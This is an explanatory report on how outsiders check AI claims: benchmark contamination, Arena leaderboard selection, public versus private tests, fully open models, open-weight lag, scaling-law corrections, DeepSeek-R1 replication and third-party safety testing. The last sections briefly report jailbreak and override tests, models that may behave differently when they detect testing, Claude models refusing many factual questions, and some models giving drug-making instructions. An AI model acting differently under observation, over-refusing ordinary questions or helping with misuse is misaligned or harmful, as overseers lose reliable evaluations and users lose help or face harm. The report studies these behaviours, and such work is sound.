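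Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such disguised copies in the training data of Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model. They searched a 1 per cent sample of the text from its main training stage and all the data from later stages. Every problem in MBPP, a test of simple programming, had at least one equivalent there, as did 76 per cent of a set of harder problems from the contest site Codeforces. They then tried published filtering methods on the copies they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent. They also found exact copies of about half of a logic-puzzle test that Ai2 had used to report Olmo's performance. (Ai2 has since corrected this.)

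To measure the effect on scores, they took 250 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and wrote four disguised copies of each question in one half. They mixed these 500 copies into 10,000 training examples and trained three small models on the result. On the half they had not copied, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the copies. Removing the leaked questions from the test, which corrected the score in the simple example, would therefore not have corrected these scores. The improvement mostly did not carry over to a related test, so the models seem to have learned patterns specific to MuSR.

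One reason for caution is that Olmo did little better than guessing on that related test, which makes the test a poor check. Disguised copies of the logic puzzles also hardly helped, while copies of the programming problems raised scores on a different programming test as well, which looks more like real learning. In addition, the group based its estimate of a realistic number of copies on MBPP but applied it to MuSR, which had no natural copies in the data they searched. The study gives good reason to doubt small differences between models' scores, but it does not show that the large gains of recent years are illusory.

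Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists this study among several that needed Ai2's open data, including one on whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs are accurate. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that readers will mistake Olmo for an unusually contaminated model because its open data makes contamination easier to find. Companies that keep their data secret avoid that embarrassment, along with fingerprint checks like Thiel's and legal action by authors.

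### Choosing the best of many scores

A benchmark without fixed questions should be harder to contaminate. Chatbot Arena, a website that began as an academic project in 2023, lets visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates a strength, β, for each model, on the assumption that model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + e^(β_B − β_A)). It uses the strengths that best fit the votes and rescales them into ratings.

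A rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so a developer who enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best rating tends to publish one that is too high. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies test versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of such testing, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

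Entering more versions should help more, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper's summary of its simulation gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20. Developers also gained an advantage from visitors' requests, which they could collect and train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of these requests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, a model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons on a test with similar requests when trained without Arena data, and 49.9 per cent when trained heavily on it. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

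Several members of the group worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena's organisers disputed the findings, saying that any developer could have entered more versions. But Llama 4's results support the main complaint. The version that reached second place was specially tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released came 32nd when Arena tested it.

### Public tests and private tests

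Outsiders can check a public test for wrong answers and badly worded questions, and rerun it themselves, but its questions will also spread across the web and into the next round of training data. A private test is less exposed to leaks, but outsiders have to trust its owner to write fair questions, keep them secret and mark the answers properly.

ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, has both public and private puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hundreds of puzzles are public, for practice. For their 2024 contest, the organisers kept another 100 private and ran each entrant's program on a machine without an internet connection to prevent leaks. Companies with closed models will not hand over their weights, so the organisers test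 those models on a third, "semi-private" set through the companies' own services, and rely on the companies not to keep the questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on that set in December 2024, when the best prize-winning program in the contest had scored 53.5 per cent on the fully private one. The organisers therefore could not use their most secure test on the strongest model. Even the private set became a less reliable test over time, because the organisers had used the same 100 puzzles in several contests and returned roughly 10,000 scores.

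FrontierMath caused a dispute over who had seen its answers. Epoch AI, a research group, released this test of very hard mathematics in November 2024 and kept nearly all of its problems private. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had passed 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on telling them. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and it was setting aside problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

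No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The public version of o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result, such as more computing time in OpenAI's test or a different selection of problems. ARC's organisers confirmed that the o3 they had tested in December was not the model OpenAI later released. Outsiders could not determine what explained the difference because they did not have access to the problems or the earlier model.

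Test owners can reduce the conflict by regularly replacing their questions and publishing the old ones for outsiders to check. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend fresh questions for this reason, and also want developers to report a second, related test beside each score. Both measures cost money, particularly when the questions are hard enough to need professional mathematicians. The companies that can best afford them are the ones whose models are being tested.

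## Projects that release whole models, and how far they trail the frontier

Some projects, such as OpenCog, BLOOM, Olmo 3 and Apertus, build an entire AI system in public and give it away. Their developers had very different amounts of money and computing power, which explains much of how each project turned out.

### Volunteers: OpenCog and BLOOM

OpenCog began in 2008, when the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues released code from their company, Novamente, as the starting point for an open AGI project. Unlike today's language models, the system stored knowledge as a network of linked concepts, and several programs worked on that network at once. One drew logical conclusions from uncertain facts, for example, while another evolved small programs by trial and selection. Goertzel hoped that each method would make up for the weaknesses of the others.

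OpenCog's contributors included volunteers, students whom Google paid to work on open-source software over the summer, and a university group in Hong Kong with a government grant. They mostly used ordinary computers, since the design didn't call for a huge training run. Anyone could download the code, and Hanson Robotics used parts of it in Sophia, a humanoid robot that became famous on television. But OpenCog never produced a result that might have persuaded other researchers to switch to it, like the University of Toronto's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and most of the field moved to neural networks. In the 2020s Goertzel's group started again with a rewritten version called Hyperon.

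BLOOM came from BigScience, a year-long research workshop that the model-sharing company Hugging Face started in 2021. More than 1,000 researchers from about 60 countries joined, mostly as volunteers, and worked in groups on topics such as data, model design and the licence. French public research bodies gave them computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer near Paris. The model has 176 billion weights and covers 46 human languages. BigScience released it in July 2022 with the code, checkpoints and part of the training data.

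The volunteers who built BLOOM matched the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, but two years later. Epoch AI estimates that training BLOOM took 3.7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Eight months after BLOOM came out, OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about 57 times as many operations as BLOOM.

BLOOM was also unlucky, because a few weeks after its training began, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind recommended about 20 tokens for each weight, and BLOOM was trained on about two. Smaller models with more training soon overtook it. BigScience had no permanent staff to train a successor, though some of its members went on to BigCode, a similar project for models that write computer code.

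### Paid teams: Olmo 3 and Apertus

Ai2, which released Olmo 3 in November 2025, is a nonprofit with salaried researchers. The late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and its main funder is still an Allen organisation, the Fund for Science and Technology. Researchers at the University of Washington and several other universities also worked on Olmo 3.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear account of the cost. The larger version has 32 billion weights, and training it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to 1,024 × 24 × 56 × $2, or about $2.75 million. This figure leaves out salaries and the experiments Ai2 ran to work out the training recipe, so another group couldn't have built Olmo 3 from nothing for that sum.

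Ai2 released its training text, the pool of nine trillion tokens from which it selected that text, all the checkpoints and the training logs. It also made a sample of 150 billion tokens for researchers with less computing power. Outsiders have used this material for work Ai2 had not planned. Ai2 says, for example, that scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern University and a cancer centre searched the training text while studying how models reason about drug names.

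An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, followed in December 2025. It scored 78.1 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, against 70.9 per cent for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B. Qwen led on a set of graduate-level science questions, 67.3 per cent to 57.5 per cent. Alibaba had trained its model on about six times as much text, so these are good results for Ai2.

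Ai2's future as a builder of large models is less certain. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and other senior researchers have left for Microsoft. GeekWire reported that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing Ai2's annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and that people familiar with the change expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said it was still developing its strategy. Ai2 still has a five-year, $152 million programme to build open models for science, with money from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. On 30 November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro* announced Ai2's latest release, a set of five small models for researchers with modest hardware. The largest has 2.7 billion weights and took about a week to train on 128 chips. These models meet a need, but they are far from the frontier.

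Apertus is a public project by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the model in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the procedures for preparing the data. *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, acknowledges a grant of computing time from the centre. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the opening of the centre's new supercomputer, Alps, prompted the Swiss to build a model. They wanted some national control over the technology, and to show that developers could respect the wishes of people whose data they used.

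That second aim caused a problem. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre's computers contacted huge numbers of websites, partly to check whether the owners had opted out of such use. Internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Blocking the centre's addresses would also have cut off scientists who had nothing to do with Apertus. Preparing the text for training slowed the shared storage for other users too. But the engineers could temporarily move chips from other work to Apertus when a deadline approached.

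The 70-billion-weight version of Apertus took about three months and more than six million chip-hours to train, over four times as many chip-hours as Olmo 3. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, it scored 9.7 per cent on a set of programming problems, while Olmo 3.1 Think scored 83.3. The comparison is rather unfair because Ai2 had trained its model to reason at length before answering, and Ai2's previous model, without that training, scored 10.6. The Swiss centre has since kept the system it built for Apertus as a permanent service, mainly for researchers who want to fine-tune existing models.

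### Public computing power

BLOOM and Apertus were both trained on machines that governments had bought for general scientific use. The main American programme for academic AI researchers, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers or for computing donated by companies. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them, and its "AI factories" help universities and small companies use them. Its largest machine is JUPITER, in Germany.

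The machines below all use Nvidia chips of the same generation, so the number of chips gives a fair idea of their relative size.

| Cluster | Chips |
|---|---|
| Ai2's, for Olmo 3 | 1,024 |
| Part of Alps that trained Apertus | up to 4,096 |
| Main section of Alps | 10,752 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 |
| Colossus, belonging to the American company xAI, in 2024 | 100,000 |

At most, the Apertus team had about 4 per cent as many chips as xAI had in 2024, and companies have built larger clusters since then. The difference is even wider in practice, because a company can give most of a cluster to one model for months, while Alps is also used for weather and climate simulations, among other things.

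The US Department of Energy plans a bigger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, and the European Commission wants several "gigafactories" of about the same size. These could train much larger open models if the people in charge were willing to give one project enough computing time. For now, public programmes are most useful for experiments on small and medium-sized models, and for fine-tuning and studying models that companies have already paid to train.

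### How to measure the lag

On a given test, an open-weight model's lag behind the frontier is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November.

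By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model's score had changed, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the previous 29 days. Moonshot had taken 64 days to catch up with the level of 1 September, but the best open-weight model was still at that level on 3 December and was therefore 93 days out of date.

The average lag over time will therefore be longer than the lag at release. Suppose a new best open-weight model appears every 120 days and is always 64 days behind the frontier at release. The lag grows from 64 days to 184 before the next release brings it back to 64. Its average is 124 days, or about four months, compared with about two months at release.

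Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier was short by historical standards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at release, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. For someone who can't or won't use a Chinese model, the best open-weight option is therefore about three months further behind.

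### Why the estimates disagree

Most other estimates of the lag from 2026 are longer. Epoch AI has published one for general ability, and its *Open-weight models* reports another for cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Their results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

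| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release in November | General | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | The best on each day, January to May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

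Averaging explains part of the difference between Raschka's 64 days and Epoch's four months. Epoch's figure also depends on what counts as catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. For example, Kimi K2.6's best estimate on Epoch's index is 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, so the two may well be equal. Comparing only best estimates, which would also be a reasonable choice, would raise the average lag from four months to six.

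The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as the 90.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8, a recent closed model. Those questions alone would suggest that there was no lag. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it was well behind even Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

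One reason is that both models get nearly all the science questions right, so their scores on the test no longer differ much. Another is that public tests are more exposed to contamination and deliberate preparation. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag on each benchmark was the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50 per cent, and an open-weight model passing the same score.

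The figure from private tests is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, but it may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on servers owned by other companies, and those companies sometimes run them badly. FrontierMath was one of the private tests, and if OpenAI's access to its problems raised the company's scores, open-weight models would seem further behind than they were. The comparison also predates Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether they narrowed the gap.

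In cyber tests, the measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the length of the tasks. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI has more short tasks than long ones and trusts the short ones more. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up.

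Epoch's October estimate of a six- or seven-month lag might suggest that open-weight models had fallen back again. That lag reaches back to March or April 2026, and in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber skills AISI had ever seen. AISI had warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would match those gains. But the two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't prove that the gap grew. Developers can also deliberately limit a model's cyber skills, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

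These estimates can't include models that nobody outside a company has tested. OpenAI took 117 days to release o3 after announcing it, so a lag counted from the announcement would be almost four months longer than one counted from the release (though the released version was different). Companies that publish weights also finish their models some time before release, so the lag between closed and open-weight companies' private models is the measured lag plus the difference between their release delays, which outsiders don't know.

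The best open-weight models appear to be two to six months behind the frontier on familiar general tests, and are probably further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. How soon they catch up depends partly on published research and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

These numbers are all for models from companies, most of which keep their training data secret. Fully open models are further behind. Olmo 3.1 Think roughly matched Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had released more than seven months earlier and which was not at the frontier even then.

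### Who uses open-weight models in science

A lag of several months matters little if an older model can already do the task, and open-weight models are often cheaper. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model didn't get as far.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, and used software to separate the models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that compare several models routinely include an open-weight one, so papers that used a single family are more revealing. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of these used an open-weight family, and 44.2 per cent used OpenAI's closed GPT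 models, down from 80.9 per cent in 2023.

Dunivin argues against reading this as a victory for open science. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for half of the open-weight choices, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in 2026. After allowing for the date and research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. If Chinese scientists were choosing openness for its own sake, they should also have used more open-weight models from other countries, but they used slightly fewer, 15.0 per cent against 18.5.

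Price, performance in Chinese and ease of access could all explain this pattern, and the study can't separate their effects. Access differs because American companies restrict the use of their closed models in China. The geographical figures are also less certain than the totals, because Dunivin could identify the authors' countries for only about 40 per cent of the papers that used Qwen in 2026.

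Olmo and Apertus appear too rarely in these papers for Dunivin to report them separately. Of the papers that relied on a single open-weight model family, more than four in five used one of seven families, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, whose developers do not publish their training data.

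## What outsiders can check, and with what access

How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer has given them. Scientists who download Qwen or Llama can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, but they cannot find out what text it learned from.

| Check | What outsiders need | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Code, with the data or weights it uses | Misreported scores, missing settings | Mistakes built into the code |
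| Replicate from scratch | A detailed paper and enough computing power | Results that depended on luck or an error | Whether the developer really used the published method |
| Inspect data and weights | The files | Leaked test questions, illegal or skewed data | Faults nobody thinks to look for |
| Test through a service | An account and the owner's permission | Harmful answers, exaggerated abilities | Rare failures, and the causes of common ones |
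| Verify an output | The output and a reliable way to check it | A wrong answer | How the model produced it, and how the model behaves elsewhere |

Rerunning the original code is usually the cheapest check, but it will probably repeat any error caused by a bug. A group that replicates the work with its own program avoids inheriting the bug. If its result differs, though, the group may not know whether the original was wrong or the paper left out an important detail. Replication can also be expensive, even for a model as small as Olmo 3.

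Outsiders who have a model's files can sometimes trace a fault to its source. Ai2 describes how researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights, internal activity and training data to study demographic bias in medical uses. They could only have measured the bias through an online service, and the owner could have changed the model between tests.

### Correcting the scaling laws

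Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published OpenAI's advice on this choice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and measured each one's loss, its average error in predicting text. They concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to *C*^0.73, where *C* is computing power, and the amount of text in proportion to *C*^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

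Other laboratories also built very large models without adding much text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per weight. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they used as much computation as Gopher had needed to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

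Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways. Two compared the models' losses. For the third, they fitted the formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited size and limited text. Under this formula, the best model size grows with training compute, *C*, in proportion to *C*^(β/(α + β)).

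DeepMind's published formula recommended 40 billion weights for Gopher's computing budget, but DeepMind had given Chinchilla 70 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated this mismatch in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) without access to DeepMind's data. They downloaded DeepMind's paper and extracted 240 dots from one of its charts. Each dot's position gave a model's size and the computing power used to train it, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01.

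When Epoch's researchers fitted the formula to these points, they got different numbers. The original margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One cause of the different numbers was that DeepMind had rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, although a comment in the paper's source file gave it as 0.2849. The rounding changes the penalty for too little text by about 13 per cent at a typical dataset size. The other cause was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them and so stopped too early. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this after Epoch published its first version.

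| Estimate | Growth in model size for ten times the computing power | Growth in text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, third method corrected | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |

For Gopher's budget, the corrected formula recommends about 72 billion weights, very close to Chinchilla's actual size. The correction therefore strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion.

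Each step depended on publication. DeepMind could compare its methods with OpenAI's because OpenAI had described them, and Epoch could recover the data because DeepMind had printed a detailed chart. Epoch didn't need Chinchilla's weights or training text, which DeepMind had not released, but it did need DeepMind's help to explain the early stopping, which the chart didn't show.

DeepMind's explanation of OpenAI's error has had to change too. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the schedule by which OpenAI had reduced the size of its adjustments during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result on public text and traced the disagreement to other causes, including how OpenAI had counted the work done by a model's last layer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice held up. (It concerns only the cheapest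 way to train to a given loss. Developers who expect many users often train a small model for much longer, because it costs less to run.)

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omitted details needed to replicate their conclusions.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company trained the model.

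DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from V3 Base, a language model it had already built. The model made several attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. A program gave each attempt 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a separate reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. GRPO, the training technique, compares each attempt with the others in its group. If 3 of 15 attempts are right, the average score is 0.2, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the 3 that scored above it. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the research for *Nature*, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek therefore needed a base model that was already good at guessing.

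R1-Zero reasoned well, but its mix of English and Chinese was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then repeated the trial-and-error training with a reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model again and used a final round of rewards to make it more helpful and less harmful.

Outsiders could test R1 immediately, but repeating its training was harder because DeepSeek had kept the training data and much of the code private. Within days Hugging Face started a public project, Open R1, to rebuild the missing parts. In March 2025 a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, which tried to repeat the R1-Zero method on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest with the same starting model, but the group's first run reached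 only 30 per cent. After several changes to the technique, the group reached 50 per cent with half as many training steps, and it published its code and data. The basic idea worked, but DeepSeek's paper alone had not been enough to reproduce the result.

Many of these replications used Qwen models, but a better score on Qwen is weak evidence that a reward method works. *Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025), trained one Qwen model with random rewards, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Llama and Olmo models made no such gain with random rewards. Because Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data secret, outsiders can't easily find out why Qwen behaves differently.

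In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised paper on R1, which was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers got DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and say more about its safety and the kinds of data used. The revised paper also put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

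Peer review did not settle whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 Base would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but pointed out that other laboratories' replications suggested the published recipe was good enough without such copying. The replications are a good reason to believe the method works, but they cannot establish what DeepSeek did. To check that, outsiders would need the training data and records.

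*Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) reports that DeepSeek withheld, among other things, its datasets, its fine-tuning code and details of the training from feedback. Outsiders also have to rely largely on the company for its cost figures. They can check whether the figures are plausible from the model's size and the reported amounts of text and chip time, but they can't tell from the finished weights how many failed runs came before.

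### A computer-checked proof from a closed model

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's closed model. Outsiders could check the proof without inspecting the model because it was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

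Volunteers certified the proof within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they first had to make sure the computer was checking the right statement, since a small error can make a statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3, which is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and 0 + 0 = 0. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

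Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Using more than one matters because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download with instructions for repeating the checks. Checking it with con-leche took just over three minutes on a large computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Compiling a long proof can take far more memory. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 500 gigabytes.

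A paper released with Lean code doesn't always come with a checked version of its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code included the theorem.

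Outsiders can use Lean to check the result on the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Anthropic. The check relies on shared work, namely a language, a library and checkers that were all free for anyone to use. But a correct proof doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed or how many attempts failed.

### Why this does not work for safety

Nobody can define "this model is safe" as precisely as Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, defines the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the requests that people might make of a model, whereas a proof of the hypothesis would cover every case.

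If testers send a model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and get no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), and a service that handled a billion requests would give about three million dangerous answers. Attackers also look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

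Claims about general ability are also hard for outsiders to check. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that Claude can do exceptional mathematics with an expert's guidance, but it doesn't show how often Claude would succeed on other problems. To check a company's claim to have built AGI by the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, outsiders would have to test the system on a broad sample of jobs, agree on what counts as good work, and confirm that the system hadn't trained on the test material.

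### Testing closed models by permission

Companies often invite private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to test a closed model before release, and government institutes do similar work. The testers typically sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company may turn off some safeguards so that refusals do not hide dangerous abilities. The testers then report to the company and publish what the agreement allows.

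METR, an American nonprofit, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, using an earlier version than the one the public received. OpenAI gave METR more information about GPT-5 for a report that August, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this condition in the report, so readers could allow for it, but they could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had asked METR to change.

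In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). All six models were already public. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models for the other.

The tests exposed differences that neither company had much reason to advertise. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more things up. The Claude models were better at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, requests designed to get around a model's safety training. In Anthropic's tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1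 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking. In one test, people had written the hostile messages by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so Claude's good score was partly to be expected. In one jailbreak test, Claude drew level with o3 once OpenAI took the automatic grader's mistakes into account. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature".

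The results also dated quickly, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published them on 27 August. Techzine reported that Anthropic had meanwhile withdrawn OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. The exchange was still useful, because a rival has the expertise to notice faults and no reason to hide them. But companies that can withdraw from an exchange whenever they like are unlikely to continue it when the results hurt them.

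None of these testers could see much of how people used the models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only the companies have the conversation logs and internal reports of safety incidents. Academics who work with a company often need its approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as medical advice or persuasion. Lack of data probably isn't the only reason, since the companies have the data and their share was no higher.

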